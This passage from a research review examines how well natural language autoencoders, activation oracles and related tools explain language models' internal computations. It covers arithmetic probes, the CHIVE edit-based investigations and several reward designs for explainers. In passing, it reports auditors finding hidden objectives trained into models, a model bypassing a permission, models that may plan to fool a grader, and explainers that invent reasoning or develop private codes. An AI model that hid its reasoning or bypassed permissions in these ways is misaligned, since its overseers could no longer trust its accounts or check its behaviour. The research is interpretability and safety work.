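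To prevent this, they had Qwen3 fill its thinking space with a row of x's before answering, and gave the oracle only the activations from there up to the answer. Its responses were less noisy than NLA explanations and often scored better. In one problem, an octopus has eight tentacles and the police want to handcuff them in pairs. The oracle described pairing eight people into four couples and gave the correct calculation:

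$$\frac{8!}{2^4 \times 4!} = 105.$$

But the oracle also wrote fluent solutions to problems other than the ones given. In one problem, 128 students had to form teams of at most eight. Qwen3 correctly answered 16, but the oracle's explanation divided 32 people by 8 and got 4. The graders gave this explanation the highest mark for coherence because none of them had reasoned before grading. All five graders skipped this reasoning for about 15% of the oracle's explanations, compared with 2% to 3% of the NLAs' explanations. Grading errors therefore account for part of the oracle's higher scores.

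*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, by Jakkli and colleagues, reports near-chance arithmetic results that fit this pattern. The oracle made up numbers regardless of the problem.

### Worse than a constant guess

To report the steps of a calculation, an explanation has to distinguish a problem with a 24 from one with a 25. To check whether the NLAs reconstruct activations precisely enough for this, Hu and Greenblatt compared the reconstructions with a constant guess, the average direction of the activations in the set.

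Across the different problems, Qwen's NLA did worse than the constant, so its FVE was negative. The same NLA has an FVE of 0.752 on its training data, according to kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. A high FVE on general text therefore doesn't carry over to a narrow set of prompts, whose activations differ much less from one another.

In a stricter test, Hu and Greenblatt varied only the price of the soup. All three NLAs did worse than the constant. Gemma's reconstructions still clearly varied with the price, Llama's varied weakly with it, and Qwen's showed no sign of doing so.

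An NLA can lose to a constant and still carry information. Write $\bar{h}$ for the average activation and $\bar{r}$ for the average reconstruction. The squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 = \|\bar{h}-\bar{r}\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|(h-\bar{h})-(\hat{h}-\bar{r})\|^2.$$

The first part of the error is a bias shared by all the reconstructions, and the second is the error in tracking the differences between problems. Suppose the constant guess has an error of 1, and the NLA has an error of 0.5 from the bias and 0.8 from the second part. The NLA's total error of 1.3 is higher than the constant guess's, even though the NLA has captured a fifth of the differences.

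Something like this happened with Qwen. After a reader suggested removing the bias, a follow-up analysis shifted all the reconstructions by the same amount so that their average matched that of the activations. Before this correction, only 10 of the reconstructions for the 39 easy problems that Qwen answered correctly beat the constant. After it, more than three-quarters of the reconstructions for the easy problems did. The NLA could evidently tell the problems apart, but its account of the steps was still wrong because it didn't reflect the price of the soup.

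### Whether the answer exists yet

An explanation can't contain an answer that the model hasn't computed. Hu and Greenblatt trained linear probes to predict the first token of Gemma's output. At the last layer, the probes were correct about 80% of the time. At layer 41, where the NLA reads, they did no better than always guessing "1", which is correct 35% of the time.

This suggests that Gemma often computes its answer only after layer 41. However, the probes had little training data and would miss information that isn't stored along a simple direction. The result is also compatible with the few explanations that do predict the output. Gemma's explanations singled out the output in about 56 of the 897 cases in the full set, and a probe that could read the output only in those cases would hardly have improved on the constant guess.

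If later layers can still change the answer, an explanation may accurately describe a calculation that the model then abandons or gets wrong. For example, Gemma answered 2 when asked for the remainder when the 100th Fibonacci number is divided by 4. The explanation correctly stated that the remainders of successive Fibonacci numbers repeat every six terms, which leads to the correct answer, 3. For 24% of the easy problems that Gemma got wrong, the explanation mentioned the correct answer somewhere. Some of these mentions are probably luck, and others may be candidate answers that later layers replaced.

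### How Qwen multiplies

Another researcher tried to read a method for a simpler task from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Asked for 7 × 24, Qwen writes the answer 168 one digit at a time. The explanation before each digit described a different multiplication:

| Digit Qwen wrote | Multiplication in the explanation | Matching digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 12 = 108 | First |
| 6 | 2 × 8 = 16 | Second |
| 8 | 12 × 14 = 168 | Third |

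Across many problems, the result in the explanation had the right digit in the right place 90.5% of the time, compared with 15% when the researcher shuffled the explanations. It looks as if Qwen's algorithm is to find an easier problem that shares the digit it needs, but the verbalizer may have recovered only the digit from the activation and made up a multiplication to go with it.

Editing the explanation gave no evidence for the algorithm. When the researcher changed the digit in the explanation and put the activation rebuilt from it into Qwen, Qwen produced the new digit only about 5% of the time. Stronger steering broke the model before it produced the intended digit.

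Qwen's errors were more informative. Qwen wrote a wrong digit in 137 cases. The explanation contained the same wrong digit in 88 of them and the right digit in only one. If the verbalizer had done the multiplication itself, and done it correctly, the right digit would have appeared more often. So the digit probably comes from the activation, although the verbalizer began as a copy of Qwen and might make the same mistakes when it multiplies.

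Qwen may not have finished computing even the digit by layer 20. A linear probe at that layer predicted the digit correctly 51% of the time, well below the verbalizer, so the verbalizer may complete part of the arithmetic itself. The probe was about as confident at layer 5, where Qwen has probably done little multiplication, so even a probe may be doing some of the arithmetic. In a separate patching experiment, replacing layer 20 activations with those from another multiplication rarely made the model give that problem's answer. The effect grew from layer 22 and was complete by layer 24. The explanations contain good information about the coming digit, but the researcher still didn't know how Qwen multiplies.

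### What may change with larger models

Some of these limits may come from the size of the models. Gemma and Llama solve few of the problems, so there may be little reasoning to find. On a similar set of easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 gets 45% right without writing out its working, and 51% when the prompt repeats the problem.

There is also direct evidence that larger models carry out hidden steps that researchers can read. *Reading Between the Dots* examines DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 as they solve tasks over meaningless filler tokens, such as rows of dots. Transplanting the stored internal state at the filler tokens from one example to another swapped the models' outputs. This shows that the state at those tokens affects the answer, whereas the slope problem lacks an intervention of this kind.

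Hu and Greenblatt think lower reconstruction error might fix some of the failures, perhaps with NLAs that read several layers or tokens. Bazzani and Mossing's results give reason to doubt this, because mentions of plausible techniques became rarer while reconstruction was still improving. But their model had 8 billion parameters, and the trend may not hold for larger ones. Hu and Greenblatt would like to know whether NLAs for the most capable models can beat a constant guess when only one number in a problem changes.

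Invented steps could become a bigger problem with larger models. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of a stronger model is also better at mathematics, so if it recovers the problem from the activation, it can write a correct and complete solution whether or not the target model solved the problem that way. Gemma's noisy explanations at least show where the verbalizer is uncertain. A stronger verbalizer might produce clean working for every problem, as the oracle did for problems that Qwen3 had got wrong.

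## Testing and training explanations on the causes of behaviour

One way to catch invented reasoning is to change the target model's prompt and check explanations against how its behaviour changes, which researchers can learn only by running the model. These experiments can also supply training data for explainers.

### Predicting what a changed prompt would do

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed such a test for the explanations models give of their own answers. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who believes this will expect the model to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If the model says no, its explanation has misled the reader about the model. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps a reader predict what the model would do on changed inputs like this one.

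Their main measure is precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{changed inputs where the reader predicts the output correctly}}{\text{changed inputs where the explanation implies an output}}.$$

A second measure, generality, is higher for explanations that apply to more varied inputs. "Eagles can fly" is precise but not general, because it applies to only one kind of bird. On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so precision can detect a bad explanation.

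Human approval can't replace this test, because precision did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation. GPT-4's explanation for why a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca was that people in a Muslim-majority country rarely eat pork, but its answer to whether pork belly is hard to find there was no. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap, in which one style of prompt produced explanations that agreed better with human reasons but reflected the models' own decisions less well.

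We can test what the model uses by changing the prompt. If we make the pens red and the answer is still 12, the model wasn't relying on the colour. This test doesn't require access to activations, so we can use it to judge an NLA, an oracle and a model's own account by the same standard.

### How CHIVE finds a cause

Researchers need to know the real cause of a behaviour before they can mark an explanation of it. Most have therefore planted one, such as a hint that suggests an answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues look for causes of behaviour that nobody planted. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

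1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses to each version, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

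In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function returns

$$\lfloor r \cdot \text{max} \rfloor + \text{min},$$

where $r$ is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1. With the inputs 10 and 2, the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

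| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original names, `max` and `min` | 87% |
| Renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Renamed `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Renamed `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Original names, without the surrounding script | 93% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |

This is strong evidence that the names cause the error and the surrounding script doesn't. The investigator's written explanation adds that the names override Gemma's own arithmetic. That may be right, but the experiments didn't examine the arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues therefore use only the measured outcomes, not the written explanations, as correct answers.

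They turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out anything in between, which keeps doubtful cases out. With 30 responses to each version, the standard error of the difference is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{30}+\frac{0.25}{30}} \approx 0.13,$$

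or 13 points, so chance alone would very rarely produce a change of 50. The false claims are hard to dismiss at a glance, because each one is a hypothesis that the investigator thought worth testing.

### No gain over reading the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether activations help predict these outcomes. A predictor model read the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. They could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the predictor separated true claims from false ones perfectly.

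| Predictor | Transcript only | With an oracle | With an NLA | With a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, with more tool calls, and without the filters that removed vague or confounded claims.

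The NLA's explanations nearly always described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated the causal link between them, which the predictor needed. Among 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the explanations that the predictor chose to read stated the link for only 3, or 0.6%. Reading the explanation of every token raised this to 1.2%. The warm start may be partly responsible, because the teacher's examples list features and expectations, not causes.

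A judge found at least one weaker clue in 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so these clues carried some information about whether a claim was true. But the transcript already supplied that information, and adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by only 0.001.

Opus 4.8 did use the NLA's text. For `randomNum`, the NLA described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. In another case, Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied it from a different tool's default setting. The NLA's text was about giving examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The activation may well have encoded a famous streamer, in which case a true claim about its content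 led Opus 4.8 to the wrong cause.

Overall, the NLA made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true claims.

This is compatible with earlier evidence that NLA text helps predict behaviour. Lek and colleagues' usefulness judge scored between 65% and 84% when predicting whether a target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, but it wasn't given the prompt. The same text may not improve the predictions of a predictor that has the prompt.

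### Why audits of altered models went better

The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find secrets and hidden objectives that researchers had trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to how such training affects activations. A model that hides the word "moon" represents the moon even while reading a prompt that doesn't mention it, so an auditor can look for concepts absent from the prompt. But the cause of the `randomNum` error is in the prompt itself. An NLA that mentions `max` and `min` is only repeating two of the prompt's many words, and nothing indicates that those two caused the error.

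This account fits the evidence, but the researchers didn't check it directly by running their prediction test on altered models. It also suggests that NLAs should be most useful where a model brings in something that isn't in the text, as with the Russian replies to English prompts.

Karvonen and colleagues give the NLA less credit for suggesting causes, even in that case. They described four behaviours from the original NLA study, including the Russian replies and the planned rhyme, to two Claude models trained before the study was published. Neither model was given any activations, but both named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, and someone would still have to pick the right guess from the three. But the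 result shows that an auditor should first ask a language model for hypotheses, then credit the NLA only with what it adds.

The result matters for safety assessments because statements about what a model believed often imply a cause. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss the statement that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass a permission. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it thought doing so was illegitimate. They conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive. They add that most of their cases are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and that a model may represent a plan to fool a grader more clearly.

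### Pressure on a model and its effect

A planted hint makes the causal question simpler. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to tell from an NLA explanation whether it had. The judge did better after the first 100 steps of NLA training, but neither more training nor any of the improved recipes helped further.

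One reason they suggest, citing the CHIVE results, is that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Probe results give reason to doubt this, at least for planted cues. Denamganaï's probe could detect from activations that a hint had caused an answer, and jaisood found something similar for social pressure.

In that study, two models answered survey questions about opinions, first without any pressure and then with some pressure towards one option, such as a sentence saying that most people had chosen it. A model counted as swayed if its answer moved to that option. A simple classifier based on word counts then tried to recover three facts from NLA explanations of the prompt's last token:

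| Fact to recover | AUC |
|---|---|
| Which answer the model gave | At least 0.98 |
| Which option the pressure favoured | 0.81–0.92 |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58–0.60 |

The last score is no better than the classifier's score from the model's answer alone. A probe on the same activations reached 0.68 when the pressure came from one person's stated preference and 0.86 when it came from a supposed survey. So the explanations conveyed the pressure and the answer, but not whether the pressure had led to the answer.

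The central comparison is sound, because running each question twice gives a measured label and the classifier was tested only on questions it hadn't trained on. But the study is small, covering only two of the released NLAs, and a word-count classifier could miss a causal statement that the NLA phrased differently each time. On a second dataset, the explanations did predict which answers were swayed, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.92, perhaps because that dataset repeats just 32 claims in many variations. The earlier experiment, in which adding a true sentence about influence didn't help the reconstructor, used this easier dataset, so its result can't explain why the explanations failed on the survey questions.

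A probe could also succeed even if the activation contains no record that the model was swayed. Models are probably swayed more often on questions they are unsure about, so a probe could predict the outcome from that uncertainty.

### Training on measured effects

If explanations lack causal links because nothing rewards them, trainers can reward them directly. Li and colleagues train explainers on the results of three kinds of measurement:

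- **Feature descriptions.** The explainer receives a direction in activation space and has to describe the inputs that activate it. An automated procedure supplies the correct description.
- **Activation patching.** The explainer predicts the outcome of swaps like the one between the prompts about Paris and Rome.
- **Input ablation.** The explainer predicts how the answer to a multiple-choice question changes when researchers remove a hint.

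A feature description is a content claim. The two prediction tasks concern what the model uses, and their labels come from interventions on the target itself. Trained explainers did far better than untrained ones on all three. They usually did best when they started as a copy of the target:

| Task | Copy of the target, trained | Different model, trained | Copy of the target, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
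| Feature descriptions | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| Activation patching | 64 | 54 | 5 |
| Input ablation | 83 | 58 | 9 |

The scores are out of 100. For feature descriptions, a judge rated how similar each one was to the correct description of a feature in Llama-3.1-8B. The other two rows give the percentage of predictions about Qwen3-8B that were exactly correct.

Some of the copy's advantage in describing features comes from sharing the target's vector format. An explainer built on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, but it scored 74 when the researchers first trained a map to align the two models' activations. Li and colleagues also note that the copy and the target are no longer quite the same model after training, because they train only the explainer.

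CHIVE provides more varied training data than hints do. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and the larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After one of its own responses, the model reads a claim about an edit and answers yes or no. Opus had investigated the smaller model, but the larger model had investigated itself, so the larger model's gains can't come from copying a stronger model.

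Both models then received prompts with hints, which the training hadn't targeted. Some hints were a user's opinion on a moral dispute. Others were cues added to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, such as a professor's supposed answer. The table shows how often each model said that removing the hint would change its answer, with Opus 4.8 reading the smaller model's transcripts for comparison.

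| Model | User's opinion, hint mattered | User's opinion, hint didn't matter | MMLU, hint mattered | MMLU, hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |

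Before training, the smaller model answered yes to almost every question and the larger model answered no. Training made both better at telling which hints mattered, although the larger model still missed most of those that did. The improvement also carried over to new CHIVE investigations, including some built from the transcripts of an automated auditing tool. On these, both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus's AUC, although Opus had no special training and saw only the transcript. This is wider generalization than earlier work had shown.

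A yes-or-no predictor needs someone to propose the edit, but an auditor would rather ask "Why did you do that?" The researchers therefore also trained both models to write the investigator's full report, with weaker results. On hints, training raised the larger model's accuracy at naming the cue only when it mattered from 59% to 68%, but didn't improve the smaller model's. The smaller model learned to give a causal explanation without learning when it was true. After training, it named the user's opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it hadn't.

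On new investigations, the trained models' reports helped weak readers predict the effects of edits but misled strong readers. The reports confidently named specific edits but were often wrong about them, and strong readers could already make better predictions from the transcript.

### Predicting behaviour and reporting reasoning

A model might predict its own behaviour from general knowledge of how such models act, or from its internal state. Philosophers call knowledge drawn from one's own internal state privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice in themselves without watching their own behaviour. To test for privileged access, researchers usually train a second model on the same data about the first. If the first model still predicts itself better, it may be using information that the second can't get.

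The results conflict. Li and colleagues found a clear advantage for self-explanation. Karvonen and colleagues found none on CHIVE claims, although they used the same pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that with such varied behaviour both models were still learning the target's general habits. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models given a record of their own past behaviour made predictions that correlated at 0.19 with what they did, compared with 0.28 for an outside model given the same record. Barez and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

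A self-advantage on hints may arise because a copy of the target can predict what the target would answer without the hint by working out the question as if the hint weren't there. The copy would tend to reach the target's answer, including the target's mistakes, more often than a different model would. This would be a real form of access, but the copy would be rerunning the computation, not describing it.

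*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate self-prediction often can't establish introspection, and that researchers need evidence that a shared process produces both the behaviour and the report. The best such evidence comes from Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change without a cue, using labels from the original model and a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The behaviour still drifted somewhat, and where this made a label out of date, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

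They then copied activations between prompts, one layer and token at a time, and measured the effect on the hint answers and on the explanations. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty. The explanations therefore seem to depend on much of the same computation as the answers, at least in this narrow task with a single kind of cue. But the explanations cover only whether the model's answer would change, and to what, not the steps that led to the answer.

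In the pen example, a model that multiplies and one that adds could predict the effect of a new price equally well. Edits to the prompt can distinguish the two methods only where the methods give different answers, for instance where one is more prone to error. Patching labels like those Li and colleagues use could in principle cover a change to the running total inside the model, but to produce them, researchers would first have to find out whether the model computes that total and where it stores it.

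## Changing the reward or the model being explained

Training on measured effects requires an experiment for every label. Other researchers have tried to fix reconstruction training or replace it with a method that takes only slightly more work. Most of these approaches change what the explanation model is rewarded for, and one trains the target model to keep its activations readable.

### Matching predictions instead of activations

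Squared error counts every direction in activation space equally, but a model's predictions are far more sensitive to some directions than to others. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers gave two models accounts of ethical disputes and asked whether the person who wrote each account was in the wrong. In a second version of each prompt, the user added that they thought the writer was in the wrong. This suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but when the researchers searched 500 of its responses, they found only 113 that acknowledged the suggestion.

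Two sampled responses differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about the suggestion. The researchers therefore fix one response and run the model over it with each version of the prompt. At every token of the response, this yields one set of next-token probabilities with the suggestion and one without. They then train a small network, the edit module, to turn one run into the other. At a layer near the middle, the module reads each activation $h_j$ and adds a correction:

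$$h'_j = h_j + F_\theta(h_j).$$

The remaining layers continue from the corrected activations and produce new probabilities $p_\theta^t$. The loss is their average divergence from the probabilities in the other run, $p_{\text{tgt}}^t$, over the $T$ tokens of the response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_{\text{tgt}}^t \,\|\, p_\theta^t\right).$$

Recovery is $1 - \mathcal{L}/D$, where $D$ is the divergence without any edit. If the module reduces the divergence from 0.20 to 0.10, recovery is 50%. If it increases the divergence to 0.25, recovery is −25%.

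For comparison, Im and colleagues trained the same kind of module to reproduce the other run's activations. It came closer to those activations than the module trained on predictions did, but it recovered only 20.4% of the difference in the DeepSeek model's predictions, compared with 47.8%. On Google's Gemma-4-E4B, training on activations could produce negative recovery, meaning that the predictions moved further from their targets although the activations moved closer to theirs.

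The better module had this advantage partly because it was trained on the quantity that the test measures and could edit every token of the prompt, whereas the other module edited only from the final question onward. The negative result on Gemma is harder to dismiss, because leaving the activations unchanged would have scored zero.

The module writes no text, so it isn't an explainer, but it helped locate the suggestion's influence, which seemed to pass largely through the question's tokens and filler such as line breaks and punctuation. When the researchers swapped the original model's activations at those tokens between the two runs, they recovered 16.2% of the difference in Gemma and 19.3% in the DeepSeek model, at least twice as much as when they swapped activations at the same number of random tokens. This is causal evidence about where the influence passes, though most of the effect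 is still unexplained.

Applying the lesson to explainers is an inference. One could insert an NLA's rebuilt activation into the target model and reward the verbalizer for keeping the predictions the same. That should favour text about information the later layers use. As with reconstruction, though, false wording could still score as well as true wording. If "a total of 12 dollars" were enough to preserve the prediction, a correct account of the steps would earn no extra reward.

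### Rewarding more than the average

Reconstruction training can also fail to reward an informative text when the reconstructor makes the best possible use of it. Let $H$ be an activation drawn from all those that receive the explanation $z$, and let $u$ be the reconstructor's answer. Both have length 1, so

$$\|H-u\|^2 = \|H\|^2 + \|u\|^2 - 2H\cdot u = 2 - 2H\cdot u.$$

Averaging over $H$ gives $2 - 2\mu(z)\cdot u$, where $\mu(z)$ is the average activation for that text. The best answer points in the same direction as $\mu(z)$, which leaves an error of

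$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|.$$

The text can therefore affect the lowest possible error only through this average. Lek and colleagues illustrate the problem with four equally likely activations in two dimensions, pointing right, left, up and down. The table adds two texts to their example.

| Text | Activations still possible | Their average | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
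| "Horizontal" | Right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "Right" | Right | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" rules out as many possibilities as "right or up" but receives no reward. Similarly, suppose a model represents "this is a test" and "this is not a test" as opposite directions. A text stating only that the model has a firm view on whether this is a test would be informative, but the average would still be zero.

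Flow-NLA, the method that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text:

$$x = a h + b\,\varepsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The reconstructor has to separate the activation from the noise, and a good text helps it do so. In their illustration, the true activation is "right", or (1, 0), and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5). The noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 on this scale. Without a text, "right" has a probability of 51% and "up" 44%. The best guess is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The text "horizontal" eliminates "up", which raises the probability of "right" to about 95%. The best guess becomes (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.008, so the text now earns a reward.

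The amount of noise matters. With almost none, the reconstructor can see the activation and doesn't need the text. With nothing but noise, it can only guess the average again. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

$$R(h,z) = -\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\,\|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\|^2\,d\lambda, \qquad \lambda=\ln\frac{a^2}{b^2},$$

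where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the text, $R$ is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor's model assigns to the activation given the text. In the example with four directions, "horizontal" gains about $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is what ruling out half of the equally likely possibilities should be worth.

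The table compares the standard reward with Flow-NLA on three models. In each cell, the standard result comes first.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Apertus-v1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the text answered correctly | 79.7% → 80.3% | 84.2% → 83.8% | 77.5% → 78.4% |
| Score for predicting whether the target answers, refuses or asks for clarification | 74.9 → 72.9 | 82.4 → 84.8 | 73.6 → 69.6 |
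| Claims unsupported or contradicted | 83.7% → 71.9% | 77.8% → 60.8% | 81.3% → 72.8% |
| Writing defects per explanation | 1.63 → 0.99 | 1.38 → 0.89 | 1.50 → 0.75 |

Explanations became more truthful and better written on all three models while remaining about as useful. But most of their claims still lacked support, and predictions of the target's behaviour got slightly worse on two of the three.

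It is also unclear why false claims became rarer. The blind spot concerns how much information a text conveys, and a false name can convey information too. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may still favour unsupported wording. Flow-NLA also differs from the standard recipe in how it initialises the reconstructor and in scoring texts with a running average of the reconstructor's recent weights, so the improvement may not come from the new objective alone. The two halves still train together, so they could develop a private code.

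### Rewarding accurate text

A more direct way to reduce hallucination is to compare the explanation with the source text and reward what matches. *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, from September 2026, does this with a method called AVPO (Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization). The explainer first learns to write out a text of up to 64 tokens from the activation at its last token. It then produces eight versions for each activation, and each version receives a score:

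$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A.$$

Another language model reads only the explainer's version and answers one question about the gist of the source and one about a detail. A judge grades the answers against the source to give $G$ and $D$. $A$ measures the overlap in names and numbers between the source and the version. If the source contains a 4 and a 3 and the version contains a 4 and a 5, half of the version's numbers are correct and it has recovered half of the source's numbers, so $A$ is 0.5.

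Training then uses pairs consisting of a version with a high score, $z^+$, and one with a low score, $z^-$. The loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(z^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+\mid h)}-\ln\frac{\pi(z^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^-\mid h)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the explainer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this round of training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the explainer makes the better version more likely relative to the worse one. Training only on the better versions hardly helped, so the contrast seems to do most of the work.

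Preference training improved an explainer of Llama-3.1-8B activations, built on the much smaller Qwen3-4B, from 0.389 to 0.624 on questions about gist and detail. The best question-answering explainer scored 0.492 and an activation oracle scored 0.423. The same language model supplied the reward and graded this test, so part of the gain may reflect that model's particular preferences. The share of outputs consisting largely of repeated phrases also rose, from 1.5% before the preference training to 37% after four rounds.

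The clearest test for hallucination used 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. This time the explainer was built on Llama-3.1-8B itself.

| Result | LatentQA explainer | Activation oracle | AVPO before preference training | AVPO after four rounds | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a name | 90% | 99% | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| Gives the right name | 9% | 1% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Gives the age to within two years | 39% | 33% | 49% | 27% | 20% |
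| Gives the right sex | 100% | 99% | 96% | 70% | 70% |

AVPO produces far fewer invented names, but the preference training can't be the reason, because the rate was already 6% before that training. The separation into two steps is a likelier cause. If the explainer's version contains no name, the answering model can answer that none is given, whereas an oracle has learned to answer every question. The preference training did not make names more reliable, and it lost most of the information about age and sex. It did help with broader meaning. On a separate set of harmful requests, the score for recovering the user's intent rose from 0.64 to 0.77.

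AVPO deliberately trains for text inversion, so even a perfect output reveals nothing about the target model's reasoning. But because the recovered text is written down, readers can inspect what an answer relies on.

Truth checks can also supplement the reconstruction reward. A forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* (2026), describes an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B that was trained with an extra reward for the share of names and numbers in its explanations that occur in the source. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. Before this reward was added, about 90% of the specific claims lacked support, yet replacing them with other claims of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.22, while rewriting the topics and styles lowered it by only 0.07. The reconstructor had evidently been relying on false details, and the verbalizer could replace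 many of them with true ones without making reconstruction worse.

Dingeto's flip test showed much less dependence on specific claims, perhaps because it changed them one at a time, whereas the forum author replaced all the specifics at once. The truth check is also crude because it accepts any name or number that occurs in the source, even if the explanation uses it in a false sentence.

Bazzani and Mossing use a language model as the judge in the final phase of training. It checks statements about the text against the source and statements about what comes next against four sampled continuations. Under their instructions, claims about the model's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing". This is sensible because the judge cannot check them, but as a result training does not correct the claims auditors care about most.

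Some facts that matter to auditors aren't in the source text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* adds a bonus to the reconstruction reward when the explanation contains a word chosen in advance, such as the secret word of a Taboo model. This bonus can teach a verbalizer to report a secret the prompt never mentions, but someone must already know examples of such secrets to train it.

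### Training the target model to be readable

All these methods leave the target model unchanged, so they can't recover details that its activations don't hold. Dingeto therefore trains the target model. RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors) adds simple linear classifiers, called heads, that read the activations at one layer and predict facts chosen in advance. The target model and the heads train together to minimize

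$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}(h(\theta),y),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, $y$ are the chosen facts and $w$ sets how much the heads count. If a head can't read a fact, training changes the target model's weights $\theta$ so that the activation carries it more clearly.

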